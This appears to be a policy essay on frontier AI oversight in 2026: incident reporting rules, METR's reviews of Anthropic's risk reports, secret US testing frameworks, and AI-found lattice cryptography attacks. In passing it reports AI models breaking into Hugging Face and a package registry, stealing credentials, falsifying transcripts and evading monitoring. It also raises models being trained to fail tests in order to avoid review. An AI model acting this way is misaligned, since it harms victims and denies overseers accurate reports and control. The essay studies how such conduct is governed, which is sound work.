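*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report incidents to governments, to each other and to independent experts. The reports would also cover near misses, which existing databases omitted. Only developers that contributed reports would receive those of other developers, and commercially sensitive details of how a model was built would go only to governments.

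A record meant to convince a skeptic should also give the sender's confidence and say who else holds evidence. Two of the summer's incidents would look like this:

| Field | Hugging Face | The PyPI package |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 to 13 July 2026; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | About an hour online; Anthropic's July account gives no date |
| System | Hugging Face's production servers, plus four accounts elsewhere | PyPI and the 15 systems that installed the package |
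| Model | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Stolen credentials and access to a security company's database |
| Confidence | High about the events, lower about the motive | High about the events, lower about what the model believed |
| Evidence held by others | Logs at Hugging Face, flaw reports at JFrog | Records at PyPI, the security company and Irregular |

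An attacker could not learn how the break-in worked from any of these fields. The last one gives a skeptic a source other than the developer. If the victim wants to stay anonymous, a government institute could contact it and report only whether the victim's and developer's logs agree. Each side could also publish a hash of its logs before the comparison, to show that it did not edit them afterwards to match.

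### What companies must report in confidence

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The details are in a code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act. Under the code, a first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It should cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in them. Officials must protect any trade secrets it contains.

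California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

The Californian definition is narrow. Most of it covers death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face's losses were far below that. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This clause might apply to the falsified transcripts, but it exempts tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and lawyers could dispute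 whether a hacking test qualifies. It is also unclear whether the European rules apply, because they cover models on the EU market and the main model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Tighter reporting deadlines would have changed little in 2026, because both sets of rules count from when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic told the public six days after finding its first three break-ins, but the January one had gone unnoticed for about six months. If the rules had required companies to keep test logs and search them promptly, Anthropic would have found that break-in much sooner.

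### Whether reporting duties discourage candour

A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly, and its lawyers have a reason to keep staff from writing things down. The summer's events partly support this objection. No law required Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts, and the search could only have brought it more bad headlines, which a rival that never searched would avoid. Fines would increase that rival's advantage.

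Aviation had the same problem. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must still report accidents immediately.

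A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure provides for mandatory reports within 72 hours, but it bars lawsuits based solely on a report and exempts reports from freedom of information requests. An AI law could do the same and still let victims sue over the break-in itself.

The aviation model would need one change to help with skeptics. NASA removes names and identifying details from the reports and does not verify most of them, so its database is good for spreading lessons but can't prove that a particular event happened. A body collecting reports of AI incidents would have to keep the full record confidential, question the victim, compare the logs, and then publish an anonymised version stating what it had confirmed.

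## METR's reviews of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public

METR, the American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done a similar job for evidence about risk. In the autumn of 2026, it studied confidential material from Anthropic, published its own conclusions, and told readers how much those conclusions depended on evidence it could not disclose.

Both of METR's reviews concern Anthropic's August risk report, which has a redacted public version and a fuller private one. In the report, Anthropic argued that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR examined the arguments about misaligned models and about AI automating Anthropic's research.

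### A review Anthropic could have blocked

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the private report and called their review relatively lightweight. The terms favoured Anthropic, which could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led to small changes but no new conclusions.

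METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but it attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator should not treat this as a plain endorsement, because a risk that is low only while models are weak will rise as they improve.

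The public version of the report describes at length how Anthropic monitors its models at work, by checking records afterwards and blocking some actions as they happen. The private version included examples, left out of the public one, that made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR did not reveal the examples, so readers can't tell how much weaker it was.

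### Eleven weeks inside the company

The second review was much larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and how much Anthropic's staff used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

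METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmark scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
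| The index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

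Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some items hard to describe without revealing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Legislators would particularly want that analysis because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

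METR published a companion piece the same day on what Anthropic had told the public in August. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on this point. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have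 been more informative.

American and British officials had cut caveats in much the same way from their public reports on Iraq in 2002. The public learned of those cuts from inquiries after the war, whereas METR revealed Anthropic's in less than three months. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

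### What a reader can infer from a redaction

METR's October review revealed that the redacted monitoring examples reflect badly on Anthropic's monitoring, which readers could not have learned from the redaction alone. Someone who had read only the public report should now think less of that monitoring, even without knowing what went wrong.

The November report is less direct. METR said that the hidden evidence had influenced its conclusions more than most of the evidence it could publish, but also that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that there is a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is a fair reading, but METR had already counted the hidden evidence when it arrived at its estimate of two, so raising the estimate for that reason would count the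 evidence twice. METR's range also stayed wide after it saw the hidden evidence, which therefore probably contains no decisive proof.

The hidden evidence probably did make METR more willing to trust the index. From the published analyses alone, a careful reader could conclude that there was a speed-up of 1.4, or hardly any. Some of the difference comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, its conclusion deserves more weight, because the evidence must have been strong enough to change the team's mind.

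Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but its agreement is not independent corroboration, because both judgments rest on the same data. Readers also cannot conclude that the cuts were necessary. METR had assessed that question a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It saw drafts of that report with and without the redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance.

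METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that apart from exceptions marked in the text, nobody had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. The November statement is alarming partly because readers can compare it with ordinary statements like this one.

### The Canadian yardstick

The Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators should disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's industry department). It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

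METR reports its purpose, uncertainty and conflicts of interest well. It gave an interval for its main estimate, showed how the result changed under different analyses, and disclosed that it had free use of Anthropic's models and that the company had the power to redact. It reports its method less well, because no outsider could repeat the November assessment from what METR published.

The Canadian guidance allows evaluators to withhold some information, such as datasets with dangerous content, techniques that would help attackers, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. It doesn't list commercial secrets. Anthropic's reason could still fit the guidance's broader exception for details that would compromise safety, if one accepts that faster rivals make AI more dangerous. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's lead over those rivals, and outsiders can't tell whether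 a particular cut was made for safety or commercial reasons. METR has read the withheld text, so it could label each cut as made for safety, commercial reasons, or both.

Cotra (2026) argues for a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, six weeks before the November report. Cotra thinks outside scientists will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can tell which are competent and which are too friendly to the company. The November report falls well short of this standard. A reader can check some of the reasoning from the index, but has to trust METR on most of what persuaded it.

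### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

The Canadian institute also distinguishes between the public, the developer and a middle group of trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, which may see more than the public under suitable controls. Anthropic treated METR as part of that middle group but did not treat a committee of the British Parliament the same way.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated that the missing information could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the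 company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it to a committee in private. Byrne has the stronger argument, since a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and the members would need technical advisers to interpret the data. Anthropic could meet both concerns by letting two or three members and a cleared adviser read the report in a supervised room, without taking copies. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which is a stronger tool than a British committee has against a company based in California.

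### A reviewer that depends on the company's permission

METR can do this work only while Anthropic gives it access, so it has a reason to be lenient. Its record suggests that it hasn't been. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published its original and updated reviews together, with an account of how they differed. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access, but a company with worse news to hide might reduce it.

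Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, promised METR "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) reported that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis.

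Losing its veto over publication matters less to a company when everyone knows a review is under way, because people would suspect bad news if nothing appeared. With a veto, a company that commissions reviews quietly could order five and release only the most favorable. Companies should therefore announce each review when it begins. Even a reviewer with the right to publish its conclusions may be unable to publish the evidence for them. METR freely published its main conclusions in November but still couldn't include most of its best evidence.

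Sharing evidence with an outside reviewer creates another place from which it could leak. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses. Its rules, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), sort information into six levels. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

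### Adding a second reviewer

METR may also share Anthropic's blind spots. Its staff come from the same small field as the people they assess, and its main published estimate uses an index that Anthropic designed. Cotra thinks scientists from outside the industry would bring a fresh perspective and different incentives, since they stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress.

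Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. This spreads the work, but it provides a second opinion only if two of them examine the same question. It would be better to give two teams the same files and have each write down its estimate before seeing the other's. One of them should include people who doubt that AI is speeding up research much. (A panel of outside cryptographers examined some of Anthropic's findings on encryption that November.)

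METR is also an American non-profit that advises American agencies, which gives foreign governments a further reason for doubt. Britain and the EU still have some basis for trusting it, because it is funded by donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and works with the British institute and the EU's AI Office. China has little reason to trust it. The nuclear inspectors are easier for governments to trust because they answer to a board of many governments. Anthropic is unlikely to let officials of a rival state read how it trains its models, but it might accept a scientist from a third country whom both sides trusted.

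The easiest fix is for the company and the reviewer to agree on the redaction rules before the reviewer sees anything. They could list what may be cut, name someone to settle disputes, and set a date for releasing each cut passage unless the company can show that it is still sensitive. Many of the secrets in the November report should lose their value within a year or two, as rivals work out the same methods. Once the cut passages were released, outsiders could check whether the evidence had supported METR's conclusion.

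## Secret government testing in the United States and its effect on Britain

METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic. From June 2026 the American government's testers apparently could not publish theirs, and the government also kept the rules for testing new models secret. In September it asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, the foreign body best placed to give a second opinion. Some of these decisions are on the official record, while others were reported by journalists citing unnamed sources.

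| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders classified tests and a voluntary framework | Official text |
| 9 June | Officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports | Unnamed sources, though the reports did stop |
| 3 August | The framework is finished, and the White House won't publish it | An unnamed White House official |
| 1 September | Protect Democracy sues four agencies for the framework | Court filings |
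| 24 September | The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI | Unnamed American and British officials |
| 11 October | The White House has dropped that request | One newspaper |
| About 30 October | A White House office refuses to release key documents | Its letter to Protect Democracy |

### The end of CAISI's public reports

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, was gaining influence in the spring of 2026. On 1 May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Four days later the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two companies had since renegotiated them. The department later removed the announcement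 from its website, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported.

Trump's order of 2 June put other agencies in charge. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department is only consulted, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

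A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

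Later coverage has supported the report. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, stated that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two anonymous former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

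Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role, was one of the first to object. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. A foreign government might discount an American agency's verdict on a Chinese model, but it could still read the report and look for mistakes.

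### A framework that companies had to remember

The June order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would help the government choose those partners. The order classified the hacking tests but not the framework, and it ruled out using either to create a compulsory licence.

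On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official added that the framework's being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials went through the document with invited companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies had marked up an earlier draft but could not scan or photograph the final version, so they were essentially relying on memory.

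Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

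Critics who agree on little else objected to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to hide the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", Fortune (2026) reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for AI, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute feared that the government was creating a licensing system in secret. Semafor added that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the framework private.

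### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse announced in July that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. One agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. No agency had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued.

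Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the procedures, including how the government decides who gets early access to a model, and says the group does not want the classified tests or thresholds. It argues that without the procedures, Congress cannot oversee the programme, courts cannot review it, and an excluded company cannot find out why it was excluded. Congress had to decide that autumn whether to renew the legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE, although the government had not published the clearinghouse's terms.

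The complaint contrasts this secrecy with the detailed accounts that OpenAI and outside researchers published within about six weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies were changing their safeguards in response, but most could not tell whether the government's review would test for the same failure. The comparison is a little unfair because a test plan would reveal more about future tests than an account of a past break-in does, although Protect Democracy was not asking for the test plan.

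The first records arrived by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. They showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. Around the end of October, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined by letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

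### Which secrets were worth keeping

The government had good reason to classify the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, or to fail if failing meant avoiding a review. A hacking test may also rely on unpatched flaws, which attackers could exploit. GOLD EAGLE has the same reason to keep its list of such flaws private.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Secrecy might keep developers from stopping just short of the threshold, but it also keeps them from knowing whether their models are covered. The order addresses this by letting the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Outsiders also need to know that the classified tests measure only hacking, because if the threshold depends on those tests alone, a model could be dangerous in biology and still not count as a covered frontier model.

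An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing the framework's procedures. Learning that a review lasts up to 30 days, or that someone logs access to the model, doesn't help anyone break into a computer. The list of trusted partners is more sensitive, because thieves could use it to find out who has an unreleased model. The government could withhold the partners' names and publish the criteria for choosing them.

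The government's most drastic decision of the summer shows why the missing evidence matters. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control order, which led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials may have found a serious danger that Anthropic then fixed. Fortune reported that the government and the company worked together on security before the models returned, which supports this explanation. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Outsiders could not rule out a political motive, because a politically motivated order would have looked the same to them.

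Critics of CAISI's new reporting line worry about the opposite error, that officials will declare a dangerous model safe because its maker has friends in the White House. A published method would guard against both errors. Even a short notice stating the model's name, the test dates, the number of tests and whether the model crossed the threshold would help, because a later leak or inquiry could expose any false claim in it.

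### Britain is asked to wait

UK AISI had been testing American companies' models before release, under voluntary arrangements with the developers, since soon after Britain set it up in 2023. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the United States had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official, who said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official said this had been White House policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

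Other evidence supports the report. Anthropic had already announced that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, and that it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not received the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

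The request may simply have followed the June order, which lets the American government see a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. But the British could not check this because the framework was secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give UK AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes the news entirely to *The Telegraph*. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The evidence for the reversal is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the original request, which officials on both sides of the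 Atlantic had confirmed.

### What Britain's own tests add

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, is an example of what Britain stood to lose. The institute used its own test to check Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability, so it didn't need to see the unpatched flaws that the company was keeping secret. The test was a simulated company network the institute had built, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

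Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the simulation in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On a separate set of expert-level hacking problems, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do it, but not how reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 11% to 60%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. It published the scores and an outline of the attack, but not the transcripts or the network's full design.

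This was better corroboration of Anthropic's claims than anything the company could have published itself, because the institute chose the network, ran the attempts and decided what counted as success. The institute's independence was limited because Anthropic had provided the model voluntarily and could stop, as it did with Mythos 5.1. The public therefore had no British result for that model to compare with Anthropic's and METR's.

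If UK AISI had only received an American summary, its endorsement would have been worth much less. Suppose a third country, such as France, thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. American testers use the test described earlier, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. France also thinks there is a 25% chance that Washington would announce a danger for political reasons, whatever the test found. France would therefore expect Washington to announce a danger for 85% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones.

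| What France hears | France's belief that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| An American warning, with no suspicion of politics | 31% |
| An American warning that may be political | 19% |
| The same warning, repeated by Britain from a summary | 19% |
| The same warning, and an alarm from Britain's own test | 49% |
| The same warning, but no alarm from Britain's own test | 6% |

If Britain repeats an American warning without its own access to the model, it adds no evidence, because it would repeat an honest warning and a political one alike. British intelligence was in this position over Iraq's biological weapons in 2002. With its own access, Britain can contradict the United States, so its agreement counts as evidence. It can also try questions the Americans didn't think of and rerun the test if a result looks odd.

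The second warning would be weaker evidence if the two tests shared questions, or if the developer gave both governments a weakened version of the model. Institutes in several countries have also tested models jointly, which makes results easier to compare but means a single design error can affect all of them.

### What each side gave up

The United States had a reasonable but incomplete case for testing first. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find some in American government systems, and repairing them takes time. Giving the model to more organisations also raises the risk of theft. A delay of a few weeks would be a small burden on a close ally if the company then waited for the British test before releasing the model.

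But the request, as reported, included no guarantee of such a wait. If a company released its model as soon as the American review ended, Britain would have no time to test it or to protect its own systems. The United States would also lose free help from CAISI's British counterpart, which had warned OpenAI about its models' behaviour in August. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

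The companies had to choose between annoying their own government and losing a tester whom foreign customers were more likely to believe. They may also have welcomed having one fewer tester. Both companies declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell how much persuading they needed.

Washington could have kept most of the security benefit by setting the order and length of the tests. In a 30-day review, for example, American agencies could have the model to themselves for the first ten days and begin urgent repairs, and UK AISI could then test it for the remaining 20. The American tests could stay classified, because the British have their own.

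## The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

The public learned twice in three days that AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on one family of encryption methods, along with the proofs and a verdict from outside experts. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but gave no details. Anyone with the right training could check Anthropic's claim, but outsiders had little evidence for judging the agencies' claim except the behaviour of people who knew more.

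### The lattice attack

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers use lattices because some lattice problems seem hard for any computer, including a quantum one. In the most common design, the public key amounts to a long list of equations in a few hundred secret numbers, with a small random error in each equation's answer. If the answers were exact, anyone could find the secret numbers with school algebra, but the errors build up during that calculation and ruin it.

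A list of unrelated equations takes up a lot of space. Structured lattices save most of it by using a fixed rule to generate many rows of numbers from one, but the rule also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose structured lattices for two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM (which lets two computers agree on a secret key) and ML-DSA (which signs documents and software).

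An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. According to the outside experts' verdict, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that if each structured component has size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Until this autumn, the number of steps in the best known attacks grew exponentially, roughly like the last column here.

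| Size *n* | Polynomial growth (*n*^3) | Quasi-polynomial growth (*n*^log *n*) | Exponential growth (2^*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^12 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^36 | 2^144 | 2^4,096 |

The attack is nevertheless useless against the real standards. The multiple of log *n* in the exponent rises with the number of components. Both standards use components of size 256, where a multiple of 16 would turn 2^64 steps into 2^1,024. The experts estimated that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond any computer. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components of the same size, whereas the new attack gains its advantage only as the components get bigger.

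Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Three companion papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but have fewer patterns for an attacker to exploit.

### The review group

On 16 November Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). Several of the cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which became public in the last days of November. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Phong Nguyen of Inria in Paris. Fourteen work at American universities, and the rest are in Europe, Singapore or industry. Members serve in a personal capacity and advise on disclosing a break, communicating with the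 people it affects and planning for resilience. Otto noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) that the group had not explained how it picks what to review or whether it has any formal authority.

The group published its verdict on the same day as the papers. It advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine methods built on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. The members expected someone to improve the attack soon, but said it was unclear whether the improvements would reduce the resources needed to break real systems.

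Anthropic published the papers so that outside researchers could check the mathematics and nobody had to trust the company or its model. But a correct theorem may not matter to a bank. To judge whether these results did, the public needed the cryptographers' estimate of how much computation the attack would take. The cryptographers used AI models to help with the estimate, but the margin is so wide that a trillionfold error would not change the conclusion.

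Some members had a stake in the matter. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both standards. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group, though he said it was independent of the company. None of the 21 members lists an employer in China. These problems are small here because the papers are public, so a cryptographer in Beijing who distrusts the group can repeat its estimate.

The two weeks of confidential review went less smoothly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) summarises an account of a closed meeting at MIT, where researchers discussed the results, and of a cryptic post by Weis that fed rumours that Anthropic had broken encryption. On 28 November *The Guardian* reported talk of major cryptographic findings at the AI companies. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, told customers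 that nothing public confirmed the most extreme rumour, of a fast way to factor large numbers. Such a method would defeat RSA, one of the main methods that protect websites. The fuss irritated many security experts. When the papers appeared, their more modest results seemed to explain the rumours, but two days later that explanation no longer seemed complete.

### Two official texts on 2 December

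The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said in a press release on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The same day, the NSA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

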